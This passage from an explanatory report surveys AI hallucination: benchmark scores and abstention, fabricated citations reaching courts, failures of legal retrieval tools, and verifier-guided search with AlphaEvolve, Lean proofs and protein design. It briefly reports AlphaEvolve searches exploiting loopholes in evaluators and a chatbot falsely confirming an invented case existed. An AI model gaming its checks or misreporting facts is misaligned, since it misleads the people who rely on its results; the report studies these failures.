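One possible reason is that the corrections mattered most to the model with the fewest errors. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets marked down. Argon made only about 450 errors on the first version, compared with more than 1,100 for Astra, so even a few dozen such questions could account for a noticeable part of Argon's total. Artificial Analysis also switched its grader from the Gemini model it used at launch to GPT-5.6 Luna, which may have contributed. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but the change in results shows that a very low hallucination rate can depend heavily on the quality of the questions.

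Artificial Analysis also publishes a sample of the new questions, so developers could train on them. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the sample was representative and that models had no special advantage on it at that time. If models later scored higher on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest developers had trained on the sample.

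### Larger models know more but don't always abstain better

Among models with published weights, larger ones tended to have higher accuracy in the 2025 results. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, both very large, were more accurate than smaller models. One would expect this if a larger model can store more of the rare facts in its training text.

Hallucination rates didn't follow size in the same way. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained better than any of the larger Claude models. In December 2026, LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, had the third-lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 8%. A small model can reach such a rate by abstaining on nearly everything, so the rate is weak evidence of how useful the model is.

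General ability was also a poor predictor of a model's AA-Omniscience score. In the 2025 results, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2 scored well on the company's Intelligence Index but badly on AA-Omniscience. The best model varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different companies and also differ in training. But they are consistent with the AbstentionBench result that Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well at three very different sizes. Knowledge seems to depend heavily on scale, and abstention on post-training.

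### Why published hallucination rates differ so much

OpenAI published an internal hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, and the figure changed between 4.2% and 2% on launch day. On AA-Omniscience, the model's rate is about 50%. These figures are compatible because they come from different tests.

The choice of denominator can change a hallucination rate several-fold. Fable 5.2 gave 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is 12% of all questions, 13% of the answers that the grader marked right or wrong, and 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Other tests count individual claims. A response with one false claim out of fifty could count as 2% false in such a test, but as one hallucinated response in a test that scores whole responses.

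The choice of questions matters at least as much. Artificial Analysis selects questions that are hard for current models, so its error rates will be much higher than those a company gets by sampling typical conversations, many of which contain few obscure facts. Internal tests are also hard for outsiders to check. They can't rerun OpenAI's, for example, to find out whether 4.2% or 2% is the better figure.

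*HalluHard* tests models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research questions and programming. The models must cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge looks up the sources to check whether they support those claims. The best system in the original study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. In a long conversation, a model can build on its own earlier mistake, which can't happen on AA-Omniscience because each question stands alone.

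Ranking models within one test is therefore more informative than comparing their rates across tests. Even a ranking may not hold for other tasks, because a model that abstains well on short questions may still add unsupported details to a long answer.

### What the test implies for a chatbot with search

Jackson and colleagues argue that a test without search is relevant even to the many chatbots that can look things up, because a model needs some knowledge to search well. For example, a programmer who asks about an "MCP" server almost certainly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that expands the abbreviation as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

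A model also has to recognise when to search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit systems that pass difficult questions to a tool. If each model searched whenever it would otherwise have abstained or given a partial answer, Argon would search for 50 of 100 questions and Fable 5.2 for only 9. If 90% of the searches produced the right answer, Argon would finish with 93 correct answers and Fable 5.2 with 87, because Fable 5.2 would never look up the 12 questions it got wrong. Argon would have more correct answers as long as more than about 76% of searches succeeded.

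This is only an illustration. Real systems often search even when the model already has an answer, which would give Fable 5.2 a chance to correct some of its errors. Searching for answers to half of all questions also adds time and expense. AA-Omniscience doesn't test any of this, because the models can rely only on memory.

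## Legal research and court filings: factual work with retrieval

Legal research is a demanding test of how much looking things up helps a model. Claims about the law in a court filing should rest on a statute or decision that the reader can find, and a false claim can make a client lose the case.

### From one filing to more than 2,000 decisions

The first well-known failure came from a chatbot working from memory. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The court fined them $5,000. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, call inventing cases the simplest kind of legal hallucination. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but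 in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that assumption naive.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026).

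Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It leaves out false citations that no court noticed. The database depends on people sending in cases, so better reporting may explain part of its growth. It can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI.

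Fabricated citations were the most common problem up to December 2025, but Social Science Space reports that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Some errors concern facts rather than law. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal containing police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Searching a case database would not have exposed this error, because testimony has to be checked against the trial record.

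### How retrieval works

Retrieval gives the model documents to answer from. A typical system prepares its library in advance by cutting the documents into passages and converting each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and compares it with the passages, often using cosine similarity:

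similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's list and d is the passage's. To get q · d, the program multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. |q| and |d| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (1, 2), a passage at (2, 3) has a similarity of 0.99 and a passage at (3, −1) has a similarity of 0.14, so the system ranks the first passage higher.

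The system then keeps the best few passages, or every passage scoring above a cut-off, and pastes them into the prompt with the question. The language model writes an answer from this prompt, usually with links to the sources. Many systems add keyword search, filters or further checks.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares retrieval to an open-book exam. A model can probably recall when the US Supreme Court decided Brown v. Board of Education, but it may have seen the date of an obscure case only once in training, or never. Retrieval avoids this singleton problem because the database needs only one copy of the document. However, the model's answer may still not follow from the passages it retrieves.

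### Where retrieval fails

The search may fetch the wrong document. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, about the "moral wrong doctrine", it used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term that sounds similar. When they asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real case, Luther v. Locke, probably because the words "judge" and "Luther" appear in it often.

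Finding the right document can take legal reasoning. One question described a plane crash and asked whether a court should grant the airline's motion to dismiss. The Thomson Reuters tool Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence.

Retrieval can put the right document in the prompt, but the model can still misread it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, cited the Supreme Court case Robers v. United States for the opposite of what the court had decided. In another answer, it presented a defendant's statement as the court's view. Lexis+ AI described the decision Arturo D. as good law while citing the case that had overruled it.

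A model may also use what it learned in training to fill gaps in the retrieved documents, or rely on it instead of them. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the "undue burden" test still applied to state abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had abandoned that test in 2022 and all three articles the tool cited discussed the change. The model had probably seen far more text about the old rule in training. This is a guess, because the researchers could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages reached the model.

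Safeguards can make errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote the sentence first and then removed any citation that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the safeguard removed the sources of the claims most likely to be false.

Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore propose testing whether a claim has "legal warrant", which requires the cited authority to exist, apply in the right jurisdiction, be current, have the legal status the system gives it, and support the claim. An invented case fails the first requirement, while Arturo D. is a real case that fails only because it is no longer current.

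### The Stanford test of legal research tools

The companies had advertised retrieval as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its assistant did not make up facts. Magesh and colleagues tested such claims in the spring of 2024 and published their study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. They registered 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't pick the ones that produced the worst answers.

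Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned points of law that differ between courts or have changed over time, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise, such as that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

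The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and properly supported, and incomplete if the tool declined, replied with something irrelevant, or gave correct information without citing anything. Another grader independently scored 48 of the answers, and the labels matched 85% of the time.

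The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages. The scores count an incomplete answer as an abstention.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | Score per 100 questions, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | +48 | +14 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | +9 | −57 |
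| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | +3 | −31 |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on as few questions as Lexis+ AI, but only because it didn't give a complete answer to most of them. Nearly half of its complete answers were wrong. It could search only articles by the company's own lawyers, while the other two tools could search cases and statutes. It mostly abstained because its library lacked the material, and abstaining did not make its remaining answers more reliable. Even so, it scores better than Westlaw's tool if the penalty for an error is above about 1.4.

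Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement, so longer answers had more chances to fail.

The researchers also recorded what had contributed to each hallucination. One answer could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

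| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool more often retrieved relevant documents but misread them. The tools were most accurate on questions that contained a user's false premise, although Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer most of those.

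All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered the same questions without searching. This comparison probably makes retrieval look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages abstention. They also deliberately chose hard questions, so the results don't show how often a lawyer's everyday questions would get a false answer, but they do refute the advertising. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) found that LexisNexis has since retitled the blog post that promised hallucination-free citations and removed its opening paragraph.

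### Newer tests of legal work

The 2024 error rates are out of date. The underlying models have changed several times, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. Nobody appears to have tested the current products on the same 202 questions, partly because outsiders have trouble getting access. Thomson Reuters refused the Stanford team three times before letting it test Westlaw's tool. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from the parts of a later comparison covered in Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*. In that comparison, the assistant from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, scored higher than lawyers on four of the six tasks it entered.

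Newer benchmarks mostly test general models. On LegalBench, a collection of short legal reasoning tasks, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.6% in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026). Whole pieces of legal work are much harder to get right. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks in which an AI agent receives an instruction and a client's files and must produce a finished document. LawNext (2026) describes one of these tasks, about a fictional $458 million takeover. The agent has to read eight major contracts and other papers, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo for the board. The task has 57 grading criteria, and the agent must meet all of them to pass.

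Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports November results on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Gemini 4 Argon came first, meeting 96.3% of the criteria but completing only 27.1% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria and completed 16.3% of the tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) had reported a best score of 14.2%, but it used different software and a different grader, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure progress.

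Most of the gap between the two percentages arises because completing a task requires meeting every criterion. A model that has an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria will meet all of them only 12% of the time (0.963⁵⁷). To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to meet each criterion 99.8% of the time. Argon did better than 12%, either because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks or because many tasks have fewer criteria.

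These scores don't measure hallucination directly, because a model can fail a task by leaving something out, and a false statement may go unnoticed if no criterion covers it. The test also runs without internet access, so it mostly measures how well models use documents they already have, not how well they find the right ones.

All-or-nothing grading suits a memo that goes straight to a client, but it is too strict for early research, where a lawyer will read the sources anyway. In a separate test of case-law research, Harvey found that a slightly wrong analysis with good citations still gave users a head start, and that answers became unhelpful once they met fewer than 60% of the criteria.

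### Invented references have become rare in the newest models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested whether 50 well-known findings about language models still held for 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT in 2023 to write short literature reviews and then looked for every work it cited. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still did.

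Queen and Zou classify this finding as expired, meaning the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of a 55% rate is 11%, so the label allows for some remaining fabrication. Individual models can also be well above the trend. Queen and Zou also found that hallucinations in niche subjects had weakened but not expired. Since the prompts asked for academic literature, the results may not carry over to an obscure ruling by a local court.

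A reference can also be real but not support the claim it is cited for, so *HalluHard* checks the content of cited sources. Vendors now acknowledge this problem, and Thomson Reuters (2026) warns that a simple benchmark score can hide it.

### Why false citations still reach the courts

If the newest models rarely invent references, delay probably explains part of the rise in court decisions about fake ones, since a judge may rule months after a filing written with an older model. Growing use matters too. If models invent a tenth as many references per filing but people use them for ten times as many filings, the courts will see the same number of fakes.

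Many users don't have the best tools. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, found that people without lawyers accounted for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database. She writes that such people depend on free or cheap AI tools because they can't afford a lawyer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They are also less able to recognise a case that sounds wrong. Most of the decisions don't identify the model, so it is hard to determine how many of the false citations came from old or free models.

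Lawyers with good resources also make these mistakes, sometimes because they misunderstand their software. Outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight court filings had contained nonexistent authorities. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who used the AI tool wrongly believed that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Her belief was reasonable enough, since some products do search a legal database, and their chat windows look much the same as those of products that don't.

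Other lawyers had a warning and still didn't read the sources. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. The cases were real, but the filing described them inaccurately, and his correction removed the quotation marks without fixing the descriptions. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. Checking even a small sample would probably have caught some of them.

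Better models could make careful checking less common. People will check every reference if half of them are fake, but may stop after looking up a hundred real ones in a row. No study cited here tests this in lawyers.

### What checking costs

A program can quickly check that a case exists, but checking that it supports a claim requires opening it, reading the relevant part, separating the court's decision from the arguments it describes, and making sure no later court has overruled it. As invented cases become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors will be real cases cited for claims they don't support, which take longer to find.

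Magesh and colleagues conclude that a lawyer who checks every claim by hand loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save. They don't measure that time, but they quote a law firm that assessed AI products and found that the need for checking made any efficiency gain hard to measure.

A simple calculation shows what the saving depends on. Suppose a research question takes H minutes by hand, the tool's answer contains n claims that each take t minutes to check, and a share e of the answers turn out to be wrong, so that the lawyer has to start again. The average time with the tool, ignoring the few seconds it takes to write an answer, is

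n × t + e × H

Suppose a question takes 60 minutes to research by hand, and a tool's answer contains eight claims that take 5 minutes each to check. Checking takes 40 minutes, and a wrong answer means doing the research by hand as well. With an error rate of 17%, the average total is about 50 minutes, so the tool saves 10. With an error rate of 33%, the total is about 60 minutes, and the tool saves nothing. All these numbers except the error rates are made up, but they show why length matters. Cutting the answer to four claims would save 20 minutes, twice as much as reducing the error rate from 33% to 17%.

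When the person filing doesn't check a brief for errors, someone else has to. In January 2026, New York judge Linda Kevins warned that such errors waste the time and money of the court and the opposing side (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). In October 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case as a punishment. The sum covers more than the time needed to look up a citation, but it suggests that the penalty L for an error in a court filing can be far higher than the cost of an extra hour of reading.

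### Who is liable for a false statement

The person who submits a court filing is responsible for it. American lawyers have a professional duty to be competent and supervise the help they use, and Magesh and colleagues argue that both duties apply to AI tools. A 2026 state court rule requires filers to verify that the authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The lawyer who removed the quotation marks had to pay $2,500 himself, but the court did not penalize his firm. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

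These rulings punish careless filing, but they don't settle whether the company behind a chatbot is liable to someone its false statement harms. Earlier cases on that question had different outcomes. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist didn't believe it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

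A company that advertises its product as free of hallucinations will find it harder to rely on such a warning. Magesh and colleagues caution legal AI companies against overstating what their tools can do, since the law also limits what they may claim in advertising.

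## Searching for programs, proofs and proteins: exploratory work with a verifier

A lawyer may spend more time checking a tool's answer than the tool saved, but some kinds of answer are easy to check. A computer can run a program and measure the result, or check every step of a formal proof, without a person reading it. A model can then make thousands of wrong attempts with little harm, because a verifier rejects them before anyone relies on them. Computer scientists call this method generate-and-test.

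### How many attempts a rare success needs

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being valid, the attempts are independent and the verifier never makes a mistake. The chance that n attempts include at least one valid output is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being valid, 1,000 attempts will include at least one valid result 63% of the time, and 5,000 attempts will 99.3% of the time. With a verifier to pick out the valid result, a model that is wrong 99.9% of the time can therefore almost always find what the user wants, even though it would be useless for answering a quiz.

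By the correctness threshold, an attempt with p = 1/1,000 is worth making only if the penalty L is below 1/999. Here L is the resources used to make and test a failed attempt, as a fraction of the value of a valid output.

Real verifiers sometimes pass invalid outputs. The table shows the expected results of 5,000 attempts, about five of them valid, if the verifier passes every valid output and some share of the invalid ones.

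| Share of bad outputs that pass | Bad outputs that pass | Valid outputs that pass | Valid share of everything that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 5 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 10% | 500 | 5 | 1% |

If a model produces 1,000 bad outputs for every valid one, a verifier that passes every valid output and catches 99% of the bad ones will still pass ten bad outputs for each valid one. Making more attempts doesn't raise the valid share, because bad and valid outputs increase at the same rate. Adding a second verifier with the same accuracy would raise it from 9% to 91%, provided the two verifiers' errors are independent.

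The attempts also have to differ. If a model has a 2-in-1,000 chance per attempt on half of its problems and no chance on the rest, its average success rate is still 1 in 1,000, but 5,000 attempts at each problem will solve only about half of them.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues identify hallucination as an obstacle to using language models for discovery. Their system, FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, addresses this by pairing a model with an evaluator. The model writes short programs that construct mathematical objects, and the evaluator runs the programs and scores the results. One problem was to find the largest possible cap set, a set of grid points in which no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points.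 The largest previously known had 496.

Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can rewrite whole files of code rather than a single function, and needs thousands of model samples rather than millions. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then prompts a Gemini model with an earlier program from its database, along with other programs and their scores, and the model proposes edits. The evaluator runs the edited program, often on easy tests first to discard poor candidates early, and AlphaEvolve stores the result in the database. Later rounds tend to start from high-scoring programs, but the database also keeps a variety of programs so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too soon.

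The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each candidate to whole or half numbers before checking it, so only exact solutions could pass.

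Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, extended this work to 67 problems and reported the failures too. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but nobody had spent the time to find. They doubt it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

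They also compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so each success cost roughly a seventh to a fifteenth as much. With a reliable evaluator, the relevant measure is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, and a less accurate model can do better on it. But on a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

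### When the search exploits its evaluator

The table above assumes that the verifier passes a fixed share of bad outputs. That share can rise when a search builds on its highest-scoring candidates, because any candidate that exploits a flaw in the evaluator scores well and is used to generate the next round. Georgiev and colleagues observed this and called it a "cheating phenomenon". For example, an evaluator that should check whether a function is positive everywhere may test it only at certain points. The search can then produce a function that dips below zero between those points. Using cheap language models in evaluators also introduced loopholes. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises users to calculate scores with ordinary code rather than a language model.

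The same guide recommends partial credit, because a nearly correct candidate can point the search in a useful direction. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another, scoring candidates by the distances between cylinders worked better than counting how many touched. But a score that rewards near misses can't confirm that a solution is exact, so such a search also needs a strict final check.

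Writing a good evaluator takes expertise. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference may be because most of Georgiev and colleagues' 67 problems already involved a number to make as large or small as possible.

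Many practical problems also come with a suitable score. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved another AI model used for planning electricity grids, raising how often it found workable solutions from 14% to 88%. The company lists many such successes but doesn't say how many projects failed, so we can't calculate a success rate from the list. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't work on tasks where someone has to carry out each experiment by hand.

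### The exponent of matrix multiplication

An evaluator can measure how good one construction is, but it can't show that nothing better exists. Showing that requires a proof, and models can now write proofs that a computer checks.

OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is an example. The exponent ω describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ operations, and Strassen's method takes about n^2.81. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications, applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, give n^2.79. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that other methods had brought the exponent down to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and on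 24 November it released another that no method can do better.

The November proof works by contradiction. It assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and uses that algorithm to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this step makes the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the algorithm can't exist.

OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. An argument that relies on an invented theorem therefore fails, however plausible it looks. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the GCY team rebuilt the proof from about 258,000 lines of Lean, and that two separately written checkers accepted it. The proof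 has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. A person still has to read that statement, but it is far shorter than the proof. For ten results OpenAI released in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader has to check twelve statements rather than 249 pages. In the matrix case, Maier read the formal statement and found that it allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the written paper also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields, which include the real and complex numbers. The written paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for matrices of each size, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

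Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now assumes any proof that comes directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, because the companies have a record of backing their results with Lean. That is reasonable for the results Lean has checked but less safe for the others. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof.

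People can check AI proofs as well. According to Maier, several researchers re-proved the October result in their own ways. Within a month, Shpilka (2026) wrote up the result for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

A verifier can guide the search or only check its results. AlphaEvolve's evaluator scores every candidate, but for the ten August results, the model used Lean only at the end. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and then it translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost about $2,000. It is unclear whether that includes attempts at problems the model failed to solve.

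### Proteins that a network "hallucinates"

Protein designers use "hallucination" in a different sense. They take a network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and change the sequence until the network predicts a clear shape. The name comes from programs that alter a picture until a network detects, for example, dogs all over it.

Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, started with random sequences of 100 amino acids, for which their network predicted only blurry structures. A program then changed one amino acid at a time, mostly keeping the changes that made the prediction sharper. The researchers had bacteria produce 129 of the resulting proteins. Of these, 27 (21%) formed well-behaved single molecules whose measurements were consistent with the predicted structures. The team worked out the detailed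 structures of three, which all closely matched the predictions.

A sequence designed this way is a proposal, not a false statement presented as fact. But the network's prediction that the sequence will fold can be false, and a search can exploit this prediction much as AlphaEvolve exploits a weak evaluator. Even the prediction of AlphaFold, a more accurate network, was too weak a test on its own of whether a sequence would work. Dauparas and colleagues (2022) found that most proteins hallucinated with AlphaFold were insoluble in the laboratory. They then had another network, ProteinMPNN, write new sequences for the same shapes, and 73 of the 96 proteins they tested were soluble.

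Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025) used AlphaFold in a related way to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Their program, BindCraft, had success rates of 10% to 100% in the laboratory, depending on the target. These rates can't be compared directly with the 21% above, because attaching to a target is a different test from folding correctly.

A laboratory has to test 44 designs for a 99% chance of at least one success if the success rate is 10%, but only seven if it is 50%. Laboratory tests are far more expensive than running a program, so protein designers can't afford a generator that is right once in 1,000 attempts. They use computer predictions to discard most candidates before testing the rest. The laboratory test is only a partial verifier, since a protein that attaches to its target in a test tube may still fail as a medicine.

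### Does covering everything valid require errors?

In all these examples, the generator makes many errors. Some theorems suggest that this is unavoidable for a generator that has to cover everything valid.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) framed the question as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. An opponent secretly chooses a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a list the algorithm knows. The opponent reveals valid strings one at a time, and after each one the algorithm must output a valid string that the opponent hasn't yet revealed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only a finite number of errors. Their algorithm does this by producing a narrower and narrower range of strings.

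A simple example shows why an algorithm might have to leave out valid strings to avoid errors. Suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers from some unknown floor upwards, such as −4, −3, −2 and so on, or all whole numbers with no floor. An algorithm that only outputs numbers higher than every example so far never makes an error but leaves out many valid numbers.

Now suppose the algorithm has to cover every valid number, and the lowest example so far is −4. Including −5 is an error if −4 is the lowest valid number, but leaving it out is an omission if there is no lower limit. More examples can't show whether a lower limit exists, because any finite set of them is consistent with both possibilities.

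In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that this dilemma is common. For many lists of languages, no model in a large class that includes next-token predictors can both avoid errors and cover every valid string it hasn't seen. They also proved that the dilemma disappears if the algorithm sees invalid strings labelled as such. In the example, learning that −5 is invalid shows that there is a floor above −5.

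A verifier supplies this kind of information. With a perfect verifier, even a very crude program can try 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, and release only the numbers that pass. It will eventually release every valid number, and although it still generates invalid ones, the user never receives them.

The result also depends on how "covering" is defined. Kalavasis and colleagues require that, at a given moment, the model be able to produce every unseen valid string. Kleinberg and Wei instead measure the share of valid strings that an algorithm outputs over an endless run. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, explain that a single algorithm can cover half of any language on a numbered list by this measure, with only a finite number of errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the opponent may present the rest as examples.

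Panigrahi and colleagues also studied algorithms that keep making errors forever, but at a limited rate. For some uncountable families of languages, an algorithm can't succeed with a finite number of errors, but it can if errors continue while their share falls towards zero. For another family, no error rate lets an algorithm cover more than a negligible share of the language. Allowing more errors therefore doesn't always increase breadth, and the researchers leave open the question of when it does.

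These theorems treat all valid strings alike, whether dull sentences or new proofs, so they aren't about creativity. Some assume an opponent who can reveal examples in the most unhelpful order, whereas Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the examples are drawn at random from the valid strings. The theorems show that a model learning only from valid examples may have to choose between errors and omissions, but not that inventing court cases makes a model better at finding new algorithms.

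### Is hallucination the price of creativity?

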